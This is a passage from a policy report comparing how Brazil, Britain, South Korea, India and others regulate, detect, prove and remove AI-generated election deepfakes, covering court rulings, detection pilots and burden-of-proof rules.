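The rule covers only "new" content, so a labelled video that a campaign published in September could stay online, since opponents had had weeks to respond. It is less clear who must obey the rule. The paragraph names no group, while Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that the rules apply to candidates and parties. Other parts of the resolution limit ordinary voters' online opinions only when they attack someone's honour or image or spread facts known to be false, and exempt messages that individuals exchange by consent in private or in restricted groups. The court's campaign rules therefore mostly don't cover a fake that spreads through family chats on the eve of the vote.

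The blackout also applies only to synthetic content that shows a recognisable person. According to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), the registrar of Los Angeles County reported that people used AI during California's June 2026 primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. American election officials now worry more about fake evidence of this kind than about fake candidate advertisements. A similar video in Brazil would not breach the blackout if it showed no candidate or public figure, although the court could still act against it as a false statement about the election.

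### Bans on false statements

A ban on false statements covers a claim whether it appears in a deepfake, a leaflet or a speech. Brazil's version is in the same article as its deepfake ban. According to the MPF, the federal prosecution service, it bars campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content to spread untrue or decontextualised facts that could damage the fairness of the contest or the integrity of the election. The court therefore has to assess both truth and potential harm, and Coura and colleagues complain that the resolution gives no measure of harm, such as how many people an item reached.

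Other countries limit the ban by subject or by type of publication. In the United Kingdom, the section of the 1983 act on attacks on a candidate's character or conduct also covers false statements that a candidate has withdrawn. *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable* (Barajas-Servin, 2026) compares it with two other laws. South Australia's law covers electoral advertisements that present something materially inaccurate and misleading as fact. It excludes opinions and predictions, and it lets the electoral commissioner request a withdrawal or retraction. Canada's law covers only false statements on listed subjects, including a candidate's criminal record, citizenship and education. In 2018, Canada's parliament dropped the requirement that the speaker know the statement is false, then restored it after a court found the law too broad without it.

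### The Bolsonaro avatar

Brazil's strict reading of its deepfake ban lasted less than four months after the Fortaleza ruling. On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president at a convention streamed live on YouTube. His father Jair, the former president, was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. An AI-generated version of Jair, with a synthetic voice, appeared at the convention and asked attendees to support his son.

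Lula's Workers' Party and its two federation partners asked the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral to act urgently, arguing that the video was illegal early campaigning and broke the ban on using deepfakes to benefit a candidacy. The court rejected the request by four votes to three on 1 September.

Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, wrote for the majority. He treated the convention as a closed party event despite the live stream. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) quotes him as saying that support addressed to party members is not necessarily propaganda addressed to voters. He also saw no sign that the party had used AI to evade electoral law. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed.

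The three dissenters, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha, accepted that the video might be lawful inside the convention hall. They considered it unlawful once the party showed it live on social media, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026).

The judges also used the case to define a deepfake for the rest of the campaign. Their definition has three parts:

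- The content is synthetic, meaning that someone produced or manipulated it with AI or equivalent technology.
- It is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording.
- It creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a person, who may be living, dead or fictional.

The ban applies only if such an item is also campaign material. It doesn't cover stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that don't look real. Mendonça had proposed the realism test a week earlier. He wanted labels to be the general rule for synthetic content and the ban to cover only audio and video that give a false impression of authenticity (Fonseca, 2026, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*). Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*, summed up his idea as a test of the result rather than the tool.

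News reports differ on what a second vote, of five to two, decided. The AP (2026) describes it as the vote on the definition, while Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) says it limited the ban to campaign material. Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques dissented, and both also opposed the realism test. Villas Bôas Cueva thought it enough that content was synthetic and meant to help or harm a candidacy, however unconvincing it looked. Azevedo Marques thought the ban was already broad. He had given his reasons in the football case two weeks earlier, arguing that a video that makes people appear to say what they never said is false in itself, even when it flatters a candidate, because voters should decide based on real events.

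The new definition makes the avatar look more like a deepfake, because it was synthetic, apparently realistic and portrayed a living man. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, wrote that the video "did not qualify", but the majority reasoned that it was not campaign material. Its date can't have settled the question, because the judges had just acted against Farias's football video as early campaigning, and that video was six weeks older. The case depended on who the audience was, and the dissenters have the better argument on that point. A party that streams its convention on YouTube expects voters to watch, and an endorsement from a former president is useful mainly because it persuades them.

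According to Meio News, the majority ruled that streaming a convention does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning, and that judges must look at the endorsement's content, language, audience and context. If the party had cut the avatar's message into a clip and promoted it in September, it would very probably have broken the ban.

The decision came 33 days before the first round, when campaigns were already producing advertisements. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that it could affect more than fifty pending cases, including videos that simulated political endorsements and reports of nonexistent opinion polls. Four of the five judges in the larger majority had been on the court since at least March, so new appointments do not explain the change of approach. A campaign that followed the strict May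 ruling gave up material that its rivals could use from September.

### Satire, dubbing and invented people

The table compares how each country's rules treat three uses of AI that look harmless. The first column applies if the item is campaign material, and the South Korean column covers the last 90 days before an election.

| Example | Brazil since September 2026 | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
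| Realistic satire of a rival, with a label | Unsettled | Banned if hard to tell from reality | Allowed unless likely to mislead |
| A candidate's speech, dubbed by AI in her own cloned voice | Banned, even with her consent | Banned if hard to tell from reality | Allowed with a label |
| A lifelike invented voter who praises a candidate | Banned | Banned if hard to tell from reality | Allowed with a label |

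It is unclear whether Brazil's deepfake ban would cover Farias's football satire if it were labelled, because the meaning of "realistic" is unsettled. The match was synthetic, showed real politicians and attacked a rival, and the judges found its images realistic enough to confuse people. It seems to meet every part of the September definition, yet the only fault cited in the August order was the missing label. The outcome depends on whether judges consider the images alone or what a viewer would believe after reading the label. Terra reports the test as realism able to confuse the voter, which would favour the labelled satire, but Meio News reports it as the ability to simulate a real recording, which a label does not change. A cartoon version would be safe from the ban on either reading but would still need a label. In the last 72 hours before the vote, even the cartoon could be unlawful,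 because the blackout paragraph has no realism test.

Dubbing a candidate's speech is the strongest case against Brazil's ban. If a candidate gives a speech in Portuguese and AI renders it in an Indigenous language in her own voice, the words are hers and listeners learn more about her views. The ban still applies, because the software has altered a living person's voice to help her candidacy and the result sounds real. She could legally use subtitles or hire an interpreter. Coura and colleagues object that the rule covers avatars, dubbing and voice clones that reduce campaign costs and improve access, even when the campaign doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The ban burdens small campaigns more than rich ones, which can pay interpreters.

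An invented voter does not steal anyone's identity. Campaigns have long hired actors to play satisfied citizens, and an invented face does much the same job for less money. But a campaign can now generate a thousand convincing citizens in an afternoon and make its support look wider than it is. Coura and colleagues would allow fictional narrators if they are labelled and do not imitate a real person. That seems sensible for a presenter reading out a policy, but less so for a supposed nurse describing a hospital closure that never happened.

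### Punishing deception or regulating technology

In all three examples, the rules bar a campaign from using AI to do something it could lawfully do by other means. Powers Gardner and Cleland oppose any such rule. They argue that conduct that is lawful without AI should stay lawful with it, and that unlawful conduct should not become acceptable because AI carried it out.

A statute that defines AI narrowly lets people switch to another tool and tell the same lie, but a broad definition can catch ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. Coura and colleagues describe a similar case from São Paulo's 2024 mayoral race. Tabata Amaral's campaign replaced a deepfake with a video that used a different manipulation technique, which the rules did not ban, and the legal challenge failed.

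One proposal favors laws against specific kinds of deception over rules on the technology. These laws would cover four things: lies about when and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or officials, fabricated endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the message was false and intended to deceive. The laws would apply shortly before voting, mainly to candidates, campaigns and their paid consultants, and would protect parody, satire and news. The proposal cites Texas's 2019 law, which covers only fabricated videos of real people that are made with intent to deceive and to influence an election, and distributed in the last 30 days before it. A federal court struck down California's much wider law, which applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it and let almost any recipient sue.

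The comparison supports narrow drafting more than technological neutrality. California's law was, as Powers Gardner and Cleland acknowledge, closer to a ban on deception than a ban on AI, and it failed because it was too broad. The Texas law has survived partly because nobody has brought a comparable challenge. Their other example, the New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024, gives mixed support for neutrality. Thousands of voters heard an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Prosecutors needed no AI statute to charge the consultant responsible, Steven Kramer, and the federal communications regulator fined him $6 million under older rules on caller identification. But a jury acquitted him of every state charge after his lawyers argued that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot and that the national party had not approved the primary. The older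 laws applied regardless of the technology used, but also depended on facts unrelated to whether the call was deceptive.

The argument for a bright-line rule is that an authority can apply it in hours. A judge enforcing Brazil's blackout has to establish that an item is synthetic, shows a candidate or public figure, and appeared after the cut-off, but not whether its message is true or what its maker intended. Avoiding those judgments also protects the authority's reputation for impartiality, which the heads of the British and Australian commissions worry about. Courts can reasonably require proof of intent before convicting someone of a crime, but requiring it to take down a video two days before a vote is too slow, especially when the maker is anonymous.

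Brazil's court called its ban objective in May, but by September applying it required judgments about how real the content looked and whom it addressed. Those questions are reasonable, since few people would want to fine a candidate for a crude joke, but judges may answer them differently. A cruder rule is easier to justify for Brazil's four-day blackout than for South Korea's 90-day one, because a campaign loses much less lawful material in the shorter period.

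### Britain's refusal and Wales's new duty

In November, British ministers refused to ban AI fakes of politicians, saying that nobody can reliably identify them. The same problem counts against labelling duties and blackouts. A campaign's denial that it used AI may be hard to disprove, so both rules work best on people who intend to comply.

A ban on impersonation is less exposed to this problem, as George Freeman's case suggests, because witnesses, diaries and the original footage can often settle what a politician said or did. Britain's existing offence of falsely announcing a candidate's withdrawal already works this way. In a British election, it would probably cover a video like the one of Catherine Connolly in Ireland if the maker knew it was false and wanted to help another candidate. It would not matter whether the voice came from AI or an impressionist. Parliament could extend the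 offence to fabricated defections and endorsements without mentioning AI. Such a law would still not settle disputes over recordings of private conversations, where the only witness may be the politician, who has a reason to lie.

Wales has accepted a wider obligation. Barajas-Servin explains that since 27 June 2026, Welsh ministers have had a legal duty to make rules against false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect who is elected to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. No other part of the United Kingdom has gone so far. The duty comes from an act the Senedd passed in March, but it forbids nothing until ministers write an order and the Senedd approves it. Ministers expect the order to be in place for the 2030 election.

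Almost every important choice remains open: whether the order covers misleading statements or only false ones, which speakers and subjects it covers, whether a person must know that the statement is untrue, and whether breaking the rule is a crime. The politics are also difficult, because Plaid Cymru, which pressed for the ban, governs without a majority, holding 43 of the 96 seats. The largest opposition party is Reform UK, one of whose members cast the only vote against the bill. A Senedd committee has also objected to creating a criminal offence through an order rather than an act.

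Barajas-Servin advises against one general offence. He would begin with lies about how to vote, demonstrably false claims in campaigns' own material, and synthetic impersonation, because an adjudicator can identify these falsehoods without ruling on contested politics. For example, an adjudicator can check a polling date against the official record. But a forecast of a manifesto's economic effects rests on assumptions that no court should have to choose between, and a promise that is later broken can rarely be proved false on the day a politician makes it.

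His list makes synthetic impersonation a separate category alongside two that apply regardless of technology, and this combination is more convincing than either approach alone. A deception rule would cover the fake ballot-counting footage that a likeness rule misses, and a separate impersonation rule would spare an authority from judging whether the fake politician's statements are true. Neither rule would need to cover the dubbed speech or the labelled cartoon.

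## How authorities find synthetic content and prove what it is

British ministers refused to ban political deepfakes partly because nobody can reliably tell what is real. Any authority enforcing a rule on synthetic media faces the same difficulty, and it also has to find the item among millions of others before voters decide. Britain's Electoral Commission tried to find and identify deepfakes in 2026, although it has no rule against them to enforce.

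### The British pilot

The Commission ran its detection pilot from April to June 2026, around the elections of 7 May in England, Scotland and Wales. It worked with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit in the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office had already tested many detection tools. In January Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that some worked and others did not, and that some did better on video, audio or text. The Commission used the results to choose its own tools.

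Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, which International IDEA compiled mainly from interviews with Commission staff, describes three planned parts: a deepfake detector, a monitoring tool that follows how stories spread and which accounts amplify them together, and a store of evidence. The process had five steps:

1. Software scanned online posts for fake audio and video that could mislead voters about the electoral process or that falsely depicted candidates. The Electoral Commission gave the examples of a false withdrawal and a fabricated clip of offensive remarks.
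2. The tools gave the content confidence scores, as Rangarajan explained to Eichler (2026), in *Fighting the Fakes*.
3. A human analyst reviewed every potential deepfake before the Commission did anything about it.
4. The Commission then chose whom to tell. Rangarajan's plan was to contradict falsehoods about the voting process in public and ask the platform to remove them. If a fake concerned a candidate, the Commission would alert the candidate or party, and it could refer serious cases to the police. It had no power to order a removal.
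5. Staff kept copies in an "evidence locker" for the police, other regulators and the Commission's own post-election reports.

Rangarajan gave the results in October, and Ball reported them. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, or about one in 20,000. Reviewers found ten of the flagged posts, about one in 15, "really quite misleading", and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police.

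The other 137 items may include both genuine recordings that the software mistook for fakes and deepfakes that were obvious jokes or too trivial to refer, so that second share is not the software's error rate.

Neither share measures what the software missed. Estimating that requires checking posts it did not flag, and random checks are a poor way to find something so rare. If analysts examined 3,000 unflagged posts and found no deepfakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged posts was fake, but three million posts could still contain almost 3,000 missed fakes. Comparing the results with a separate search would be more informative. If fact-checkers working independently had found 20 fakes among the same posts and the software had caught 12 of them, its catch rate would be around 60%, and probably lower for obscure items that neither search was likely to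 find. An authority can also plant test fakes and count how many the software catches.

The Commission published its findings on the English elections in September. *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) reports that the pilot found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread, while around one in ten people the Commission surveyed said they had come across one. The figure in Wales was 12%, according to *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026). Demos found 30%, but it asked a broader question.

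Ten referrals are consistent with one voter in ten reporting a deepfake, because voters report what they believe they saw and many of them may have seen the same clip. The software may also have missed many deepfakes. Around a quarter of voters told the Commission they saw or heard a deepfake during the 2024 general election. That was a different kind of contest with far more national coverage, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that deepfakes are becoming rarer.

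### Three hours, whoever is responsible

The Commission wants to warn candidates about a significant deepfake within three hours of its appearance, because Rangarajan thinks a clip takes roughly that long to go viral. India also has a three-hour limit, but it runs from when a party learns of the deepfake or a platform receives an order. The British target is much more demanding because it includes the time spent finding the deepfake. However, it requires only a warning, and the deepfake may still be online afterwards. The pilot's published totals do not show how often the Commission met the target.

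The video of Catherine Connolly's supposed withdrawal from Ireland's presidential race was up for three days and drew several hundred thousand views, Rangarajan told MPs, although only a few hundred interactions came from genuine Irish voters. He said that in Britain the Commission would have contradicted such a video very quickly, because it would know whether a candidate had withdrawn. But the Commission does not know what a politician said in a private meeting, and no British body regulates the content of campaign material in general.

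To save time, the Commission does not try to identify who made a deepfake, an approach Rangarajan calls "perpetrator neutral". A false polling date does the same harm whoever posted it, and the Commission lacks the means to trace long chains of bot accounts. Finding out whether a clip came from a foreign government, a domestic activist or one sharing the other's work can take weeks or months.

This approach has drawbacks. Britain's powers against foreign interference depend on who is behind an operation, and they belong to other agencies. If the Commission never passes on its evidence, those powers may go unused. Those agencies may need the copy in the evidence locker, because platforms and posters can delete the original within hours. Neutrality also means the target has to respond. A national party has press officers who can publish a denial at midnight, but an independent candidate for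 a district council may not see the warning until morning.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

Deepfakes are rare among the posts an authority scans, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A hypothetical detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts would raise about 30,000 false alarms in three million posts. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, that is 2,500 hours of work, or nearly five people working full time for the three months of the pilot. They would also have to cover evenings and weekends to meet a three-hour target.

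The table applies that detector to a whole stream of posts and to a small set of complaints. All the numbers are invented. The detector catches 90% of deepfakes in both cases.

| | Whole stream | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 3,000,000 | 200 |
| Deepfakes among them | 100 | 50 |
| Deepfakes caught | 90 | 45 |
| Genuine items wrongly flagged | About 30,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.3% | About 97% |

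The software is the same in each column, but a flag means something quite different. An authority that knows only that its detector is "90% accurate" cannot tell whether to trust a particular result. It also needs to know the false alarm rate and roughly how common fakes are in the material it checks.

The British software's false-alarm rate must have been far below 1%, because it flagged only 147 posts. It may have first discarded posts unrelated to candidates, or the Commission may have acted only on very high confidence scores. A high threshold gives analysts fewer false alarms to review but misses more fakes, and the Commission would need to test the software's detection rate to know how many.

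Eichler points out that wrongly calling a genuine recording a deepfake could itself spread misinformation. If an official body made that mistake, it could help a politician dismiss a damaging recording. Human review reduces the risk only if the reviewer has evidence besides the detector's score, such as the original footage or accounts from people who were there.

### What detection tools can establish

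Voters and journalists may well turn to ordinary chatbots to check suspect content, but these are a poor substitute for specialist tools. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

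Specialist detectors look for statistical traces that generation tools leave in their output. They learn those traces from examples, so they can miss content from a new generator until they are retrained. Political clips on social media are also harder to judge than clean test files, because the traces can blur when platforms compress uploads or when users crop them, add captions or film them off another screen. An authority should therefore test a detector before every election, using recent political clips from the platforms it plans to monitor.

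Some misleading clips contain only one synthetic part. The MP Emily Darlington told Rangarajan about 73 TikTok accounts that combined real news footage of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, with AI-generated audio announcing policies that did not exist. The accounts had posted more than 6,000 videos since May 2025, 197 of them in one week in December. A tool that examined only the pictures could pass all these videos as genuine.

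Other misleading clips need no AI. In a 2025 by-election in Scotland, Reform UK spent an estimated £20,000 to £25,000 on a Facebook campaign that included an edited video of the Scottish Labour leader, Anas Sarwar. Text on the video claimed he had said he would prioritise the Pakistani community, which he had not said in the original footage. *Fake News, Real Concern* (Carman, 2026) puts its reach at over a million impressions. A perfect deepfake detector would have correctly classified the footage as real. Anyone who compared it with the full speech would have found the problem in a few minutes.

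Authorities can also check for watermarks and provenance records. A watermark is a signal, usually invisible, that an AI tool builds into its output and that matching software can read later. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about which camera or program produced it and how it was edited. Either can provide much firmer evidence than a detector's guess. A valid watermark shows that a particular tool generated the item, and a valid record from a camera helps a journalist defend a genuine recording against a politician who calls it fake.

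The absence of a watermark or provenance record proves very little. Most genuine recordings have neither, a screenshot or upload can strip out a provenance record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, even where the law requires developers to mark their output. These methods will identify careless users and help honest ones, but an authority that treats unmarked clips as probably genuine gives determined forgers an advantage.

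### Complaints, reports and fact-checks

Candidates are often the quickest source of reliable information, because they know what they have said and done. Parties also have lawyers and volunteers watching their rivals, at no cost to the authority. But candidates can complain only about items that somebody has noticed, which favours parties that can pay people to look. Some complaints will be tactical, such as claims that a real but embarrassing recording is fake.

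Members of the public can see fakes that parties and scanning software cannot, such as one shared in a family chat group. Carman advises voters to report suspected deepfakes to the platform or through the Commission's website. These reports are bound to vary in quality. Sam Hartley, the Commission's policy director, has cited research in which 59% of young people said they already found it hard to tell true from fake in online politics.

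Reports may also follow party lines. In a February 2026 survey for the Scottish Election Study, about 735 people answered questions on deepfakes, AI-generated news, foreign trolls and dark money. Labour voters were the most worried about the influence of these things and Reform UK voters the least. Carman thinks the most plausible explanation is that people worry about manipulation when they believe it targets their own side. If so, an authority that counted reports would be measuring which party's supporters felt most under attack, so it should treat reports as leads to check, not as evidence of who is cheating.

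Fact-checkers ask whether a claim is true as well as whether AI was used, so they would have caught the Sarwar advertisement. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Because Full Fact chooses what to check and covers all subjects, this share is weak evidence of how much political content online is synthetic. Researchers can play a similar part during a campaign. In Ireland's 2025 presidential election, they flagged 85 posts as electoral disinformation and 13 as harassment, but platforms acted on only 13 of the 85, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026).

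AI developers can find synthetic content that others miss because they can see how people use their tools. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Ahmed quotes a researcher who said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The British pilot, which looked for fake audio and video, was not built to catch written articles like these.

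Since each route misses different things, an authority should record how it learned of every item. The overlap between routes is the cheapest way to estimate how many items they all miss. A detector is much more useful for checking items that people have already reported than for scanning everything, as the second column of the table shows. Scanning is still useful in the first hours after a fake appears, before anyone has complained.

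### Who should do the monitoring

In January the committee's chair asked Rangarajan whose job it was to deal with the fake Starmer videos, and he replied that he did not think it was anyone's. By October, after running the pilot, he still doubted that the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale. He wanted a stronger national capability and thought others could do the work better, as long as the Commission could use the results. The Commission already has to defend itself against 30,000 to 40,000 cyber-attacks a month, including phishing emails.

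Ofcom, the communications regulator, is an obvious alternative, but it has no clear mandate either. Darlington told PoliticsHome that the Commission has no real remit online, the Online Safety Act does not cover elections, and Ofcom has been busy with other priorities. The Online Information Advisory Committee, which the act required Ofcom to set up, is wary of a broad mission. Its October report (Online Information Advisory Committee, 2026) argued that overreacting to disinformation may be a greater threat than disinformation itself. The committee wants the authorities to define specific problems before they choose remedies.

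MPs have also considered a national centre against disinformation. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told the Commons committee that he was agnostic about it. The work would range from teaching civics to secret operations against foreign agents, and he thought ministers should decide what they want to do before creating a body to do it.

A government department has the money and the technical staff, but it answers to ministers who also stand for election. If the Home Office decided which political posts to examine, opposition parties would reasonably ask whether it looked as hard at fakes that helped the government. They might ask the same about a commission, but it could give a better answer because it is formally independent. The pilot sensibly left reviewing and referring posts to the Commission, while a government unit helped to deliver the technology.

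The arrangement should disclose more than three totals from a conference panel. Full Fact's *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy* calls for transparent and accountable systems for handling information incidents in elections. At a minimum, the monitoring body should publish its selection criteria, its tested error rates and the number of referrals by party. Parties could then see whether the system treated them alike, and outsiders could check whether it worked.

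Central monitoring can make online abuse easier to trace than leaving each politician to cope alone. The Scottish Parliament has been bringing together the analysis of online abuse against its members, and Rangarajan said this had already led to a successful prosecution, because analysts could trace the abuse to its source. A member's own staff, deleting messages one at a time, would probably have missed the connection.

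### Who has to prove it

In court, the person who complains about an item normally has to prove that it is synthetic or manipulated, which is hard when the only evidence is a compressed copy of a clip from an unknown account. Under the March 2026 rules of Brazil's electoral court, a judge may shift the burden of proof when digital manipulation is hard to demonstrate, Courthouse News reported. The person who posted the item and the platform may then have to explain how it was produced and prove that it is authentic.

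The rule deals with the problem that British ministers gave as a reason for doing nothing. A judge who cannot tell whether a clip is real still has to decide, and a burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence is unclear. The rule places that burden on the side that usually has better evidence. A campaign that made a video has the original files, the editing project and the names of the people who worked on it, and can produce them quickly. Its opponent may have only a detector's score and a denial. A campaign that expects to explain its material also has a reason to keep proper records.

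The reasoning is much weaker when the poster did not make the item. A voter who reposts a clip from a chat group cannot know how it was made, and a platform knows even less. A platform that might have to prove that a stranger's video is authentic will find it easier to delete the video, whether or not it is real. If the poster is anonymous and abroad, no one will respond, and the judge will have to decide by default.

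The most serious risk involves genuine leaks. A journalist who publishes a secret recording of a candidate may be able to prove that it is real only by naming the person who made it. The candidate can claim that AI produced it, as Mubarak Ardol did in Sudan, and hope that the judge shifts the burden of proof to the journalist. The rule would then increase the liar's dividend, because a false denial would force the journalist to prove that nobody used AI.

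Judges can reduce these risks because they have discretion over when to shift the burden of proof. They could shift it only to candidates, parties and people they pay, who control their own material. They could first require the complainant to give a specific account under oath, for example of where a candidate was at the time of the alleged speech, and penalise false accounts. Journalists could show a judge their evidence in private. A judge who shifts the burden when deciding whether to take down a clip should return it to the accuser when deciding whether to cancel a candidacy, because removing a clip for a few days on uncertain evidence is a smaller wrong.

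Timing limits how much these safeguards can achieve. If a genuine recording of a candidate appears on the Friday before a Sunday vote, the candidate can cast doubt on it as long as the publisher cannot prove by Sunday that it is real.

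## Removing content and punishing those responsible

After an authority proves that a video is fake, the video stays online until the poster or the platform removes it. In Brazil, a judge can order both to remove it. In India, designated state officials send notices to platforms while the Election Commission oversees the vote. South Korea's election commission can itself demand deletion, while the commissions in Ireland and Britain can only request it.

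| Country | Who decides | Deadline | If the platform refuses | What the poster can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A judge | Set in the order, often 24 hours or less | Fines and shared legal liability | Appeal to the full court |
| South Korea | The election commission | Without delay | A fine | Object to the commission within three days |
| India | State officials designated under the Information Technology Act | Three hours from official notice | Loss of legal protection for what users post | Complain to the platform or go to court |
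| Ireland | The platform | None | No penalty | Use the platform's own appeals process |

### Brazil: the football video in court

A candidate, party or prosecutor can ask Brazil's electoral courts to remove a post, and can request an urgent order before the other side has answered. To get an urgent order, the applicant must show that the complaint is probably justified and that waiting would cause harm, a test the courts take from the ordinary code of civil procedure. A single judge decides first, and the other judges then confirm or overturn the order.

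The Liberal Party used this procedure against Lindbergh Farias's unlabelled AI football video. It told the court that the video had 30,600 views and 283 shares, on an Instagram account with about 727,000 followers. The judge, André Mendonça, found a risk of harm because such videos spread quickly and their effects are hard to reverse. That reasoning would apply to almost any post by a well-known politician, and 30,600 views is a small audience in a country with more than 150 million voters.

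The order in the TSE case applied to both the politician and the platform. Farias had 24 hours to take the video down or pay a daily fine. Instagram, which received a copy of the decision, also had 24 hours to remove the post and had to tell the court what it had done. All seven judges confirmed the order on 14 August 2026, two months after Farias posted the video.

The party had also asked for automatic blocking by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognise copies of a file and stop people uploading them. Mendonça refused for the time being. He also declined to order removal across all of Meta's services or to warn other platforms in advance. He reasoned that blocking future posts nobody had identified could also block legitimate criticism, news reports and discussion of the case. He was willing to reconsider if the party found specific copies, or showed that people were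 spreading them in a coordinated way or trying to evade the order.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's own March 2026 resolution is harder to reconcile with that caution. It makes a platform that knows about a removal order share liability if it leaves up identical or substantially equivalent content, even without a new order. Mendonça's order covered one web address and Farias's own reposts, so Instagram could reasonably be unsure whether it had to search for copies on other people's accounts. Deleting everything similar would be safest for the company, but it would also remove the journalism that Mendonça wanted to protect.

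Brazil's judges have gone further when a post attacks the election itself. According to the news site Brasil de Fato, a 2022 resolution let the electoral court's president extend a removal order to identical copies without a new request. Platforms had two hours to remove such content, or one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. The Supreme Court upheld the resolution in December 2023 (Leite and Azeredo, 2025, *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*).

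Court procedure also adds delays. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução TSE n.º 23.608/2019* (2019), courts deliver urgent orders between 8 am and midnight unless the judge sets other hours, so an order signed at 1 am could wait seven hours before anyone has to act on it.

Platforms must remove some content without waiting for a court order. The March 2026 rules require them to remove unlabelled synthetic campaign content immediately, on their own initiative or on a court's order, and make them liable if they don't. Platforms must also act without an order against other content, including false claims that discredit the voting machines. In those cases the platform has to give the user its reasons and a chance to appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post. But the user has to prove that the post was lawful, so someone whose post a platform wrongly deleted must go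 to court in the middle of a campaign to get it back.

Leite and Azeredo describe how this could go wrong. A candidate tells a platform that an old, genuine video of him arguing against a policy he now supports is an unlabelled AI fake, and the company deletes it for fear of a penalty. They propose giving the person who posted a disputed video 12 or 24 hours to respond, except in clear cases such as incitement to violence. That delay is sensible in August, but on the day before the vote it would leave a real deepfake online for most of the time that matters, so a judge would need to be able to shorten it.

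### What Brazil's caseload figures count

Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reported that the court had received 804 technology-related actions in the presidential race by 21 October, four days before the second round. That was about two and a half times the comparable figure of 325 in 2022. The figure in 2018 was 388.

The 804 complaints include AI cases, but also disputes about social media strategy and about when a WhatsApp channel counts as part of a campaign. They cover only the presidential race, while regional courts handle cases about governors and members of Congress. The figure counts complaints filed, whether or not the court found a violation. Campaigns may have filed more because they saw more violations, because the 2026 rules gave them more to complain about, or because suing a rival makes news. The number mainly measures the workload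 of the court, which had to decide many of these cases within days.

Leite and Azeredo studied how the regional courts applied the 2024 AI rules in that year's municipal elections. They searched the courts' databases for "inteligência artificial" and found 310 rulings between March and December 2024, some of which mentioned AI only in passing. Urgent removals begin with decisions by a single judge, which the search left out, so it can't show how many posts the courts removed. The researchers also read a few rulings closely, which shows how judges reasoned but not how often they found a violation.

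Several of those cases concerned WhatsApp, and the outcome depended largely on how far a fake had travelled:

- In Sergipe, someone used AI to make a mayoral candidate appear to praise an opponent. The court accepted that the video was manipulated but found no violation, because there was no evidence that it had spread widely.
- In Maranhão, a fake of a woman preparing to run for mayor appeared in an open group with more than 700 members. The court treated it as unlawful campaigning.
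- In Pernambuco, screenshots showed WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" notice on videos that accused a mayor and a councillor of crimes. The court took that notice, together with the number of groups and the seriousness of the accusations, as proof that the videos had gone viral.

Judges also disagreed about crude fakes. A Maranhão court excused a mock television bulletin announcing that a town's missing councillors had turned up after three years, because it was plainly a joke and showed no sophisticated manipulation. The same court condemned a video that made local politicians appear to confess to corruption. It reasoned that lawyers might find the editing clumsy, but the video targeted a town of about 45,000 voters with very different levels of education. In its 2026 ruling against the Fortaleza candidate, the TSE rejected the first approach by holding that the power to deceive was irrelevant,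 but its September definition made realism relevant again.

The Pernambuco and Minas Gerais courts disagreed about whether expert evidence was needed. In Pernambuco, two citizens had been fined R$20,000 for spreading the videos, and the court saw no need for a technical examination because anyone could hear that the voices did not match the pictures. In Minas Gerais, a lower court had fined a council candidate R$50,000, barred her from running for office for eight years and ordered that she lose any seat she later took up as a substitute. The regional court quashed that ruling because nobody had examined the audio. One of its judges could tell that someone had cut the recording, but not that AI had altered it. Both decisions make sense if the required proof rises with the penalty, although the Pernambuco fine was large for private citizens, at R$5,000 more than the candidate in Fortaleza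 had to pay.

### Orders from officials: South Korea and India

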